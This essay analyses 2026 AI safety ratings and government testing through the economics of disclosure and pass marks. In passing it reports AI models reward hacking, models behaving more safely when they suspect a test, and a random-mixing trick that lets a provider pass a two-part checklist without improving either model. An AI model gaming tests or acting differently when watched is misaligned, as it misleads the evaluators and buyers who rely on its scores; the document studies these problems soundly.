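Several private organisations rate the safety of AI companies or their models. These ratings are only a few years old, so they lack the long record that restaurant grades and refrigerator labels have. But one can still ask which rule in the theory each rating resembles, and whether the AI market meets the theory's conditions.

### The ratings of 2026

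The broadest rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition in July 2026. Its staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as how a company tests for dangerous capabilities, what its safety framework commits it to, and whether employees can safely report concerns. Seven outside experts give each company a letter grade in the areas they know best, and the Institute averages the grades. Anthropic scored highest of the nine companies, with a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4), and Mistral, a French company, scored lowest, with an F (0.33).

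*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, compares how well the safeguards of four leading models stop people from misusing the models to cause serious harm. By its measure, the gap between the strongest and the weakest was more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI also published a pass mark, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which sets out the kinds of misuse attempt that any leading model should withstand. It stresses that meeting the standard does not make a model secure.

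Two trackers publish detailed scores for models. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones. Without the second part, a model that refused everything would rank first. The security company Gray Swan publishes failure rates on 17 criteria, including reward hacking, in which a model uses a trick to get a high score instead of doing the task. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, the rates ran from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

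| Rating | What it covers | What it publishes | Nearest rule in the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Companies' safety practices | Letter grade and exact score | Full disclosure |
| Minimal Standard for Safeguards | Models' resistance to misuse | Whether a model meets the standard | Pass/fail |
| Artificial Analysis Safety Index | Models' refusals and answers | Exact score | Full disclosure |
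| Frontier Hazard Tracker (Gray Swan) | Models' behaviour on 17 criteria | Exact rates | Full disclosure |

Other projects also publish detailed results. Scale AI's *Fortress* gives each model one score for risky answers and another for needless refusals, and the nonprofit SaferAI rates companies' safety frameworks.

The AI Safety Index publishes each company's exact score beside its letter grade, so the letters don't make the rating coarse. OpenAI scored 2.28, just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. If the Institute published only letters, OpenAI would get the same result as a company that scored 2.0, and would have a strong reason to gain another 0.02. Readers who can see both scores have no reason to treat 2.28 very differently from 2.30. The Institute's scorecard lists OpenAI's grade as C and its text lists it as C+, but this matters little because the score is published too.

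The letters could still have some effect if most people notice only the letter, as many refrigerator buyers notice only the Energy Star label. The Institute also prints letters without scores for the six areas. Those grades are coarse, but they hide little because there are so many steps between F and A+. FAR.AI's pass mark has the same limitation as the overall grade, because its leaderboard shows how far apart the models are.

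### Grades since 2024

The Institute has published four editions of the index.

| Company | Nov 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 | Score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D | F | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- | D- | 0.87 |
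| xAI | D- | D | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | F | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F | 0.33 |

Four of the six companies in the first edition now have a higher grade than they did then. Most of the improvement came before December 2025. Since then, four companies' grades have fallen and only Meta's has risen.

These grades cannot show whether the index made any company safer. The Institute grades the companies with the most capable models, so there is no similar group of ungraded companies to compare them with. The companies also faced other pressures during the same period, including the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and new state laws in California and New York. The Institute notes that several companies published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached.

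The index's indicators and expert panel have changed too. In 2026 the Institute added indicators for major safety incidents and for military use, either of which could lower a company's grade without any change in its behaviour. TIME reported that the first panel included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, but he was not on the 2026 panel.

A company can also raise its grade by publishing more about what it already does. The Future of Life Institute relies mainly on public information and cannot verify what companies tell it, and it acknowledges that this makes poor transparency hard to distinguish from poor safety. Answering its survey is one of the indicators, and in 2026 xAI failed to return the survey for the first time. The Institute's website lists improvements that each company could make "with relatively modest effort", such as publishing a whistleblowing policy. Following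 this advice would raise a company's grade but might not make its models safer.

A better test would compare practices within each company. If the index changes what companies do, the practices that the Institute told a company to fix should improve more than its other practices. The 2026 edition kept 35 indicators from the previous one, so researchers could make this comparison.

### Do developers know the rule before they invest?

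In the theory, the regulator announces its rule and sticks to it, and developers then decide how much to spend. AI ratings only partly meet this condition.

The AI Safety Index publishes its indicators, but the experts each decide how much weight to give them, and the Institute keeps their individual grades confidential. A company can therefore tell roughly what will raise its grade, but not how much a given improvement will raise it. The Index's new indicator for military use also covers decisions that companies made before the indicator existed.

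FAR.AI publishes its standard in advance, which makes it easier to plan for. But FAR.AI intends to raise the standard as attacks and defences evolve, and reports that the most robust safeguards took more than a year of steady investment. A developer that starts work on today's standard may therefore face a stricter one by the time it finishes. Gray Swan's tracker has also changed quickly, since 12 of its 17 tests are new.

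Raters have a good reason to keep some details of their tests private. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* quotes Max Fenkell of Scale AI as saying that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they do well on the test without improving in general. Scale therefore keeps its test questions private. This doesn't conflict with the theory as long as the developer knows what the test measures and what score it needs, just as drivers know what a driving test requires without knowing the route.

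A harder problem is keeping a rating coarse, because a pass mark loses its effect as an incentive if buyers can see exact quality elsewhere. AI developers publish long reports on their own models, and several independent trackers publish exact scores. A rater could not hide a model's moderate safety if others published measurements of it.

### Do buyers pay for safety?

The evidence that the market rewards safer AI is indirect. Artificial Analysis designed its index to help people choose models, and decided which harms to start with after hearing from industry partners, including Nvidia and Microsoft. Business customers apparently care about at least some kinds of safety. An airline or a bank that uses a chatbot to answer customers' questions could suffer if the chatbot gave them dangerous advice.

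Bad publicity can also change what companies do. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, give the example of contract clauses that stopped departing OpenAI employees from criticising the company. OpenAI removed the clauses after the news site Vox reported on them. But removing a clause costs little, so the example is weaker evidence that publicity would make a company spend heavily on safety.

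Other evidence points the opposite way. Anthropic lost a contract with the Pentagon, a large customer that wanted fewer safeguards, because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model. The Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development at dangerous thresholds, and that some had made a pause depend on what competitors do. If customers or investors had valued these pledges highly, the companies would have had more reason to keep them.

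Companies' replies to the index give little sign that a poor grade loses them business. The Independent reported that OpenAI responded to the December 2025 edition by describing its work with independent experts on safeguards and testing. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes Mistral's objection that the index penalises open models, which customers can adapt and add their own safety controls to.

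Stronger evidence would come from a study like the one of Los Angeles restaurants, which measured revenue before and after the grades appeared. Researchers could track how much customers use each AI model before and after a rating comes out, though new models appear so often that it would be hard to separate the effect of a rating from the effect of a better product. FAR.AI and Artificial Analysis both published new ratings on a known date in 2026, so researchers could start by comparing the rated models with similar unrated ones.

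Investors and insurers would have a reason to use a rating if it predicted losses. AI companies already face such losses, since families have sued OpenAI and Google over deaths that they blame on chatbots. However, the AI Safety Index also grades things like a company's position on legislation, which may matter a great deal for public safety but be of little use for predicting an insurer's claims next year. A narrower rating, based on incidents and test results, would probably suit insurers better.

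Buyers who care about safety still have to find the rating and believe it. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues model a market in which developers choose whether to make a safe product, and users can follow a media outlet's verdict on each developer. Suppose a sale is worth 1 to a developer, making the product safe costs 0.4, and the verdict is correct with probability p. If every user follows the verdict, a safe developer earns p − 0.4 on average and an unsafe one earns 1 − p, so the safe developer earns more only if p is above 0.7. If the verdict were no better than a coin toss, developers would have no reason to spend anything on safety.

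In their simulations, safe development also collapses if reliable information costs users too much. The model's payoffs also suggest that once every developer is safe, a user does better by adopting products without checking, because checking has a cost and the verdict is sometimes wrong. But if nobody checks, developers can neglect safety again without losing users. A free and simple rating reduces this problem, which is one advantage of a letter grade over a long table of test results.

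### Harm to people who are not customers

Buyers often pay for only a share λ of the value of safety, and λ may be especially low for AI. A customer bears some of the cost if a chatbot invents a refund policy. But if a customer uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, the victims are patients who may never have used the model, and the customer wanted it to be less safe.

The existing ratings differ in how much of this wider harm they cover. Artificial Analysis rewards models for answering harmless requests, which customers want, as well as for refusing harmful ones. The AI Safety Index covers many things that bring customers no direct benefit, such as whether a company has a credible plan for keeping control of AI more capable than people. Companies do worst in that area, where none has a grade above D+ and six of the nine have an F. The theory would predict such low grades if λ were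 close to zero, but they don't prove that a lack of customer demand is to blame, since the problem is also technically difficult. If λ is close to zero, even the best pass mark would achieve little.

The least safe developer matters more than the average safety across developers suggests. FAR.AI points out that someone whose request one model refuses will probably try others, so security depends heavily on the weakest models that people can reach. If one developer improves its safeguards and another leaves the rating scheme but keeps selling, the people most determined to cause harm will switch to the second. A high pass mark that some developers ignore could therefore do very little to prevent this kind of misuse. Ranking safeguards from weakest to strongest also has a drawback that a restaurant grade doesn't, because it shows these people which developers have the weakest safeguards.

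### Few developers, and rivals who respond

In the theory, each developer's reward depends only on its own rating, and buyers compete until they pay what the product is worth. The AI market is closer to the reverse, because a few developers compete for many customers and can serve each additional one at little cost.

Suppose two models are alike except for safety, with qualities of 2 and 1.5. The weaker developer can cut its price almost to zero, so the stronger one can charge only about 0.5, the value of its advantage. If the weaker developer improves to 1.9, it still earns nothing, and the stronger one's reward falls to 0.1. If both reach a pass mark of 2, neither earns anything from its safety spending. A developer that expects its rival to meet the mark may therefore not invest in meeting it. Real models differ in many other ways and customers don't switch instantly, so developers keep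 more of the reward than in this example, but competition can still remove much of the reward that a pass mark relies on.

Competition can also weaken commitments directly. According to the Future of Life Institute, some safety frameworks let a company relax its requirements if competitors do not have similar ones. One of the institute's reviewers thought that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

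With so few developers, the regulator also has trouble setting a pass mark. To see how much, suppose that nine developers have abilities equal to the nine scores in the July 2026 index, that costs are quadratic, and that buyers pay the full value of safety. The numbers are only an illustration, because the index grades practices and not products.

| Rule | Developers who invest nothing | Average quality |
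|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | 0 | 1.27 |
| Lower censorship, mark 0.66 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Lower censorship, mark 1.30 | 2 | 1.35 |
| Lower censorship, mark 1.74 | 3 | 1.35 |
| Lower censorship, mark 4.02 | 6 | 1.34 |
| Low pass at 0.66, high pass at 3.36 | 0 | 1.56 |

Single pass marks set at very different levels give almost the same average, and none beats full disclosure by more than about 6%. Two passing grades work much better than one because of the gap between the top three developers and the rest. Xiao recommends a low pass and a high pass in this case.

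Small mistakes in setting the mark also matter more than they would in a large industry. Raising it from 1.30 to 1.31 makes a third developer give up, and the average drops to 1.21, below the average under full disclosure. A regulator of nine companies would do better to set the mark clearly below the highest one that a developer will accept.

### Developers and the firms that build on them

Many people use a large developer's AI model through another company's product, such as a travel agency's chatbot. Both companies affect how safe the chatbot is. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that sells access to several competing firms. Accidents harm these firms, for example by damaging their reputations, so they will pay more for a safer model.

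In Tsoy's model, competition makes firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents takes sales from its rivals. When two firms sell moderately similar products, each gains about a third more from cutting its own costs alone than it would if both cut theirs. But adding firms can lower safety, because more competition also shrinks profits, which weakens the incentive to invest.

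The developer tends to underinvest because it bargains with its customers over the access fee. If it charges a subscription, it captures a share of the gain from safety equal to its bargaining power. Suppose this share is one half, and that 100 items of the developer's safety training data are worth only 10 of a customer's own, because they fit the customer's task less well. The developer then collects a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. The final products are just as safe, as long as customers also do some safety training, because each customer adds enough of its own data to reach the same total. But the industry pays more than necessary for that level of safety.

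In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard never lowers investment. But Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) find in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a weak standard can backfire. They study a general-purpose developer that invests first and a specialist firm that then adapts the developer's AI model. A simplified version with only safety shows how this can happen. Suppose revenue equals the final product's safety, the two firms split it equally, and each pays the square of the safety it adds.

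| Minimum standard | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Profit of each (developer, specialist) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19, 0.19 |
| 0.45 for the final product | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.23, 0.02 |
| 0.3 for the developer, 0.6 for the final product | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.21, 0.21 |

With no standard, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever the developer supplies, and the product exceeds 0.45. If a standard then requires the specialist to reach 0.45, the developer knows the specialist must meet it anyway, so it does nothing and leaves the specialist to do all the work. Standards for both firms prevent this, and here both end up with higher profits.

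Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the simpler costs in Laufer and colleagues' model and to its lack of competition between specialists. Another difference is that the specialists in Tsoy's model aim for a fixed total level of safety, so they already do less when the developer does more, and a weak standard changes nothing. Which model is more realistic depends on whether firms that adapt AI models have a target level of safety or simply add their own safety measures to the developer's.

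A pass mark works like a minimum standard if buyers pay nothing for products that fail. A low pass mark for finished applications could therefore let the large developers do less. The 2026 ratings mostly avoid this problem because they cover the developers or their models, and Laufer and colleagues find that a standard for the developer alone does not backfire. But such ratings leave out whatever the specialist adds, which is Mistral's complaint. For example, Artificial Analysis tests open models without separate safety filters, although a firm using such a model could add them.

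Both models leave out much that matters for AI policy. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, and neither model includes competition between large developers.

### Can tests measure a model's safety?

A laboratory test of a refrigerator is useful because the refrigerator works the same way in a home. An AI model may behave differently during a test, and newer models sometimes suspect that they are being tested. Suppose a model behaves safely in half of real situations but always does so when it suspects a test, which happens in 90% of test cases. It will score 95%. A model that suspects tests equally often but behaves safely in 80% of real situations will score 98%. The test shrinks a 30-point difference in safety to 3 points.

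If buyers took the scores at face value, each unit of real safety would earn a developer a tenth of its value, and under full disclosure the developer would invest a tenth as much. Buyers could correct for this if they knew exactly how often each model suspected a test. But if the first model suspected a test in 95% of cases and buyers assumed 90%, they would think it behaved safely in 75% of real situations when the true figure was 50%.

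Training that makes a model better at recognising tests raises its score just as better behaviour would. This is a form of score inflation, and it can happen without the developer intending it or even knowing about it. As with other score inflation, a strict pass mark makes it worse.

Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, have another weakness. Sayash Kapoor of the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that older methods check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, and miss serious mistakes along the way.

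Combining several tests creates further difficulties. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies a regulator that sees only a sample of a service's behaviour. The regulator can keep out every provider that breaks the rules without driving away those that comply only if a random mixture of two failing services always fails too. A checklist of requirements often doesn't meet this condition.

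Suppose that to pass, a service must refuse at least 60% of harmful requests and answer at least 60% of harmless ones. One model refuses every harmful request but answers only 40% of harmless ones, and another answers every harmless request but refuses only 40% of harmful ones, so both fail. But a provider that sends each request to one of the two at random will score 70% on both measures and pass without improving either model. Someone with a harmful request could keep asking until the more permissive model answered.

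An average score closes this loophole, because a mixture of two services cannot have a higher average than the better of the two. However, an average can hide a serious weakness in one area. For example, Anthropic has the highest overall score in the AI Safety Index despite a D+ for existential safety.

### What governments test and publish

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), known until 2026 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests AI models for the US Commerce Department. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report from November 2026, describes an agency with no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. CAISSI used to publish reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, but stopped, and in August members of Congress began asking why.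 Former officials also said that the White House had asked CAISSI's staff to report to it informally, which worried critics who wanted independent findings.

The report contrasts this with cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national safety standards. No AI agency has a comparable system of public safety grades. In July 2026 CAISI's parent institute, NIST, unveiled a platform for grading AI models, but *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes it as measuring performance in selected areas.

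The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing AI models in August 2026. The order behind it asks companies to let the government see powerful new models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The framework was still secret in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

A government that tests models and keeps the results to itself has chosen what the theory calls no disclosure. Officials can still use the results to warn a company about a problem, prepare for an attack, or intervene. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. But buyers can't reward safety based on results they never see, so any incentive has to come from the threat of government action.

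Dean Ball, who proposed private certification with liability protection, has also argued for voluntary government testing. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) doubt that the president has the legal authority to make companies submit their models for testing. They propose that companies let CAISSI test models with significant new abilities two or three weeks before release, so the government can help hospitals, local authorities and others strengthen their defences. They think companies would agree, because no company would want to have skipped the tests when the news reports a wave of cyberattacks.

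That argument depends on the public knowing which companies took part. Otherwise a developer could decline without penalty, like the Los Angeles restaurants that were free to hide a poor grade. If CAISI published a list of the models it had tested before release, buyers could at least tell which developers had declined. The list would set a very low pass mark, but it would reveal nothing useful to an attacker.

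CAISSI can test models before release with questions that no one else has seen, so outsiders could not easily reproduce its results. It could publish only whether a model's safeguards met a standard and keep the details confidential. That would be a coarse rating in the theory's sense, and it would avoid giving the public a guide to each model's weaknesses. But the public would have to trust a pass from an agency whose independence is already in doubt. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept important AI outputs on "institutional faith" without verifiable evidence. As a compromise, CAISSI could publish the standard and the testing method, and let independent experts check the confidential results.

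FAR.AI suggests that governments could require its minimum standard when they buy AI systems, which would give developers a reason to meet it even if private customers didn't care. Suppose private buyers pay for a fifth of the value of safety, and a government that makes up 30% of the market pays for all of it. Buyers then pay for 44% on average, and the highest mark that a developer of ability 1 will accept rises from 0.4 to 0.88. The benefit depends on government agencies wanting safer models, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that some want fewer restrictions instead.
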